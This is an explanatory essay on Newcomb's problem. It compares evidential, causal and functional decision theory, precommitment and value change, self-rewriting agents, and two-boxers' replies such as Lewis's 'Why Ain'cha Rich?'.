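An agent that follows evidential decision theory takes one box because doing so is evidence that the opaque box contains $1 million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent should expect $990,000 if it learns that it is about to take one box and $11,000 if it learns that it is about to take both. It doesn't have to believe that its choice affects what is in the box.

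Functional decision theory gives the same two figures for a different reason, because the agent chooses as if it were determining both its choice and the prediction.

The last two routes, evidential and functional theory, give different recommendations if both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the person to leave the $1,000 even after seeing the million. Someone who can already see the million gets no further evidence that it is there by leaving the $1,000, so evidential theory recommends taking both boxes. Functional theory still recommends taking one, because people who followed a procedure of taking both would hardly ever find the million there. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that many one-boxers in an undergraduate class agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning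 also supported one-boxing in this version. They had been thinking about the advantages of being committed to one box, and few of them were evidential theorists.

| Route | Are the original values kept? | Attitude to the $1,000 | If the agent can see a full second box |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wanting to leave the $1,000** | No | Would rather not take it | Leaves it, if the new preference covers this case |
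| **Being bound** | Yes | Wants it but can't take it | Leaves it, if the bond covers this case |
| **Evidential decision theory** | Yes | Wants it, but taking it would usually be bad news | Takes it |
| **Functional decision theory** | Yes | Wants it, but expects a procedure that takes it to find no million | Leaves it |

### Before the prediction

Suppose the predictor examines people at noon and offers them the boxes in the evening. It is now eleven in the morning. A woman who follows causal decision theory expects to take both boxes, but she has a pill that would make her want to leave the $1,000. She wants as much money as possible, so we can measure her present utilities in dollars. If the predictor's accuracy is p for both kinds of people, then

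expected value of being a one-boxer = p × 1,000,000

expected value of being a two-boxer = (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The first is larger if 2p − 1 is more than 0.001, or p is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin flip. If p is 0.99, the pill raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so it is worth up to $979,000 to her.

The earlier formula for the value of a change gives the same answer. If the predictor treated her as a one-boxer and she then took both boxes, she could expect $991,000. She therefore gains $980,000 from the predictor's response and loses $1,000 from her own later act.

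Causal decision theory recommends the pill, because taking it at eleven affects what the predictor will find at noon. It would also recommend locking the $1,000 box, or learning to follow functional decision theory, if she could do either in time. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so.

The calculation assumes that the predictor will notice the change. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) considers a policy-maker who could change how people make decisions, for instance through education, and asks which decision theory would leave them best off. In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on how much the change affects the prediction. If becoming a one-boxer raises the chance of a full box by Δ, it brings an average of Δ × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so it is worthwhile only if Δ is above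 0.001. If the predictor recognises one-boxers and two-boxers with the same accuracy p, Δ is 2p − 1, so p must again be above 0.5005.

But a predictor can be accurate without responding to the change. It might use only age, sex and education, and be right about 90% of people because those with similar backgrounds tend to choose alike. The pill doesn't alter the woman's background, so Δ is zero and taking it costs her $1,000. Sjölander suggests that a predictor might also use signs such as eye movements or brain activity, which a person's way of deciding could affect. The pill could then be worth taking.

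### After the prediction

At one o'clock, the predictor has finished. Spencer and Wells show in *Why Take Both Boxes?* that causal decision theory then values taking both boxes at exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the agent believes about the second box. The pill would now make the woman leave $1,000 behind without affecting the prediction, so she would pay almost that much to avoid it. Two hours earlier, with the same values and under the same rules, she would have paid up to $979,000 to get it.

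Causal theory may recommend one-boxing if the predictor works by simulating people. A commenter on the online discussion *Why one-box?* asks how someone facing the boxes can know that they aren't the simulation. If they are, their choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose the woman thinks there is a chance s that she is the simulation, and she cares about what the real person will receive. Taking one box then gains s × 1,000,000 on average and costs (1 − s) × 1,000, so causal theory recommends it if s is above about 0.1%. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) asks whether reasoning about which observer one might be could make causal theory recommend what the agent would have committed to earlier. This argument doesn't apply if the predictor uses a questionnaire, or if the simulation cares only about itself.

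### An agent that rewrites itself on Monday

A program that can edit its own code may be able to change its whole method of deciding. Suppose a causal agent first gets this chance on Monday. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that it would turn itself into an agent that, from then on, does whatever would have been best according to Monday's causal reasoning. That reasoning counts only the effects that a rewrite on Monday can have.

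Arbital's *Son of CDT* (CDT is causal decision theory) describes how such a successor would handle Newcomb's problem. If the predictor examines the successor after Monday, the successor takes one box. If the predictor examined the original agent on Sunday and used what it learned to predict the successor, the successor takes both. If the predictor is perfect, the successor gets $1 million in the first case and $1,000 in the second. It might face both offers on the same evening, with identical boxes, and choose differently because of when each predictor gathered its information.

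Soares and Fallenstein give a similar example with twins. Each twin gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that follows causal decision theory and knows it is about to be copied will rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. But if the twins can rewrite themselves only after the copying, neither will, because each believes it can't influence the other's decision. Both then defect and get 1.

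This complicates the argument for goal preservation, because the twins have the original agent's utility function but make choices that the original would have paid to prevent. To protect its aims, an agent that uses causal decision theory may therefore need to change its decision procedure as well as keep its utility function.

The importance of the date can also make the agent easy to exploit. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a researcher has stolen a program's original code and can use it to predict the program's actions. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. Before he decides, the program can rewrite itself to refuse. If it were the kind of program that would do so, the researcher would see that in the stolen code and leave the program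 alone.

A causal agent doesn't rewrite itself. It reasons that the researcher is basing his prediction on a copy it can no longer affect. If he is going to release the virus anyway, refusing to pay would turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent might pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite that would have protected it.

### Whether a theory should recommend itself

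Soares and Fallenstein describe causal decision theory as "unstable under reflection", because an agent that follows it and expects to face Newcomb's problem will choose to stop following it. They and Yudkowsky, among others, think this shows that the theory is defective. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A decision theory should identify the choices that best serve the agent's values.
2. How to make decisions tomorrow is itself something an agent may be able to choose.
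3. Applied to that choice, causal theory recommends deciding in some other way whenever a later predictor will respond.
4. So by causal theory's own standard, following causal theory is not the best way to serve the agent's values.
5. A theory that already recommended what the agent would have committed itself to do would not need replacing in these cases, and would therefore be better.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) attributes two-boxing to how a causal agent compares its options. The agent's disposition influences both its action and the prediction, but the agent imagines changing the action while holding the prediction fixed. It does not model its decision procedure as affecting both.

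Even a good decision theory can recommend its own replacement, so the argument can't rest on the claim that it never does. If an eccentric offered a million dollars to anyone who stopped following functional decision theory, a functional agent that wanted money would have reason to accept. Defenders of functional decision theory reply that this reward depends on how the agent thinks, and that they claim an advantage for their theory only where the reward depends on the choice alone, as in Newcomb's problem.

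The agent that rewrites itself on Monday raises a harder problem for causal theory, because the successor the theory recommends also does badly. A causal theorist can explain that the successor treats Sunday's predictor differently because Monday was the agent's first opportunity to influence its own code. But the successor still leaves with $1,000, when an agent with the same values and a different theory could have had $1 million.

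One-boxing is not enough to make a theory a good replacement. Soares and Fallenstein say that evidential theory, which one-boxes, is also unstable, and they describe a case in which it would cost an investor a lot of money. An investing program thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that will cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts how the program will respond to a request for $100 million. He sends the request only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't pay.

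An evidential agent that receives the request pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. But the payment can't prevent a scandal. An agent disposed to pay loses $100 million if there is no scandal and $150 million if there is one, an average of $100.2 million. An agent disposed to refuse loses $150 million if there is a scandal and nothing otherwise, an average of $0.6 million. A causal agent that adopted evidential decision theory to win the $1 million in Newcomb's problem could lose far more than that to this researcher.

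Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, argues that higher average winnings in Newcomb's problem don't show much, because for almost any two theories there are cases where each does better than the other. He describes a series of choices in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory.

### The two-boxer's reply

Two-boxers agree that one-boxers usually end up richer. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), Allan Gibbard and William Harper concluded that if someone is good at predicting irrational behaviour and rewards it generously, irrational people will do well. David Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) gives a similar answer to the taunt in its title. It argues that the riches were "reserved for the irrational" and that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million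 in the boxes when they chose.

Some defenders of two-boxing say it is unfair to compare the winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers, because the second box is usually full for one-boxers and empty for two-boxers. When it is full, people who take both boxes get $1,001,000 and people who take only the second get $1,000,000. Gallow presents the dispute as a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*. Erica says that long-run riches are evidence of rationality if people repeatedly face the same choice and choose the same way each time. Chloe objects that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities.

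Yudkowsky has proposed, as a principle of rationality, that "you never end up envying someone else's mere choices". A two-boxer called Rachel seems to break it, since she envies Irene, who took one box and got the million. Chappell replies in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* that Rachel envies the disposition that led the predictor to fill Irene's box, not Irene's choice. Rachel would most like to have had that disposition when the prediction was made, and then to take both boxes anyway. Like Parfit, Chappell concludes that a disposition can be worth having even if acting on it is irrational.

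A two-boxer can therefore accept the whole calculation in favour of taking the pill at eleven. As *Why one-box?* explains, they can agree that a one-boxing theory is the best one to adopt for future predictions, and still say that taking both boxes is the rational decision once the prediction has been made. One commenter challenges this by replacing the million with the life of the two-boxer's daughter. The two-boxer would give the same answer, because her survival depends on what kind of person her parent was when the prediction was made. The higher stakes make that answer painful to give without showing that it is wrong.

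Schwarz argues that an agent that has bound itself doesn't decide to take one box in the evening, because by then it is blindly carrying out its plan. So in his view, a rational agent might end up one-boxing, although it couldn't rationally *decide* to do so.

Changing one's values avoids this limitation. A woman who took the pill at eleven can still take both boxes in the evening, but she chooses to take one because she now prefers to leave the $1,000. Given her new values, her choice is right according to causal decision theory. This is the only one of the four routes in which the agent chooses to one-box and a causal theorist can approve of the choice.

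#### How strong the reply is

Schwarz challenges the assumption that it generally pays to be a one-boxer. In a case called *Newcomb's Revenge*, a demon fills the second box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone who faces the demon should take both boxes. If the demon never makes mistakes, people with a one-boxing disposition get $1,000 and people with a two-boxing disposition get $1,001,000.

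If predictions are 99% accurate in both cases, a one-boxing disposition gains $979,000 on average each time someone faces the original problem and loses $980,000 each time they face the demon. Someone who doesn't know which they will face should therefore become a one-boxer only if the original problem is at least slightly more likely. Schwarz sees no reason to think it is. A reader replied that people constantly decide whether to trust others by judging whether they would abuse that trust, while vengeful demons are rare. That seems right about everyday life, where being trustworthy usually gains people more opportunities than it loses them. But this reason for being trustworthy depends on how the world happens to be, so it doesn't show that one-boxing would be rational in every possible world.

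The twin prisoner's dilemma is a better example for one-boxers, because nobody in it rewards irrationality. Two causal agents who know they are identical both defect and get 1 each, when they could have cooperated and got 2 each. A causal theorist can say that each twin is unlucky to be playing against a defector. This is an odd kind of bad luck, though, because each twin can be sure that any good reason it finds for cooperating will also persuade the other.

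Even some two-boxers think causal decision theory goes wrong in certain cases. Spencer and Wells describe a predictor who tries to frustrate people. Each person may take an envelope containing $40, box A, or box B. The two boxes contain $100 between them. If the predictor expected the person to take A, it put the whole $100 in B, and if it expected them to take B, it put the $100 in A. If it expected them to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Whatever the person believes about the prediction, the expected contents of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more. Causal decision theory therefore never recommends the envelope. But the predictor is usually right, so people who choose a box will usually find it empty, and Spencer and Wells think they should take the $40.

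Spencer and Wells still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A person there can know which option would leave them with more money, because the two boxes together always contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whereas a person choosing between boxes A and B can't know which one has the money. If Spencer and Wells are right, the argument for two-boxing holds even if causal decision theory is false, so showing that causal agents do badly in other problems isn't enough to refute it.

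### Whether a better theory makes changing values unnecessary

An agent that already follows functional decision theory doesn't need the pill, because it takes one box anyway and usually gets the million. It also does well when the predictor made its prediction on Sunday, whereas a causal agent that can first change on Monday thinks it is too late. So if a predictor responds only to the choice it foresees, a better decision theory can replace a change of values.

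However, the agent has to be capable of following the theory. A commenter on *Why one-box?* imagines transparent boxes that contain something a person values deeply, such as the lives of close friends. The commenter doubts that a human could leave one of the boxes behind, even if they had earlier wished to reprogram themselves to do so. If someone would give in at the last moment, the predictor will probably foresee it. For such a person, coming to want to leave the box may be more realistic than leaving it while desperately wanting to take it, though neither sounds easy.

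Now suppose a different predictor fills the second box only for people who don't care about money. A woman who loves money can't get the million by resolving to take one box, because the second box will be empty whichever boxes she takes. Under functional decision theory, she should therefore take both and leave with $1,000. To get the million, she would have to stop caring about money before the predictor examines her.

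Whether that would serve her original values depends on what she would do after the change. She wants to own as much money as possible, but someone who doesn't care about money might give it away or not bother to collect it. Suppose she would collect the million and leave it in the bank, but would also take a more enjoyable job and earn $600,000 less over the rest of her life. By her original values, the change gains her $1,000,000 and costs her the $600,000 and the $1,000 she could have had anyway, so she comes out $399,000 ahead. If she would also give away half of the million, she would be $101,000 worse off.

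She could reduce these losses by planning ahead. Before taking the pill, she might arrange for any winnings to go into a trust that she can't give away. If the prediction depends only on what she wants on the day of the examination, she could use a pill that wears off after a week. She would then want money again and have a million dollars in the bank.

Most people want money mainly for what it buys. Suppose a man wants it only for his brother's medical treatment. He already qualifies for the million if the predictor objects only to people who love money for its own sake. If it objects to any desire for money, he could lose that desire by ceasing to care about the treatment, but then he might not spend the million on it. He would do better to arrange for the hospital to receive the winnings before he stops caring.

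Decision theories can still differ on when such a change is worthwhile. Suppose the predictor filled the box yesterday if it foresaw that the woman would stop caring about money by tonight. Causal theory recommends against taking the pill today, because the box is already full or empty and the pill would only make her earn less. Following functional theory would not itself change her desires, but the theory recommends taking the pill if the expected gain is large enough, because the predictor based its forecast on how she would decide about the pill.

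In other cases, neither a better theory nor different desires would help. Chappell imagines a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose capacity for rational thought is above a low threshold. People could escape only by becoming worse at reasoning, whatever their desires.

Ordinary life is often less clear-cut than these examples, because people use desires as evidence of future choices. The lender who distrusts people fond of money does this. A borrower who follows functional decision theory may be certain to repay, since a decision procedure that didn't lead to repayment would rarely get loans from anyone who could predict it. But if the lender can see that the borrower loves money and can't see how he makes decisions, the borrower still won't get the loan.
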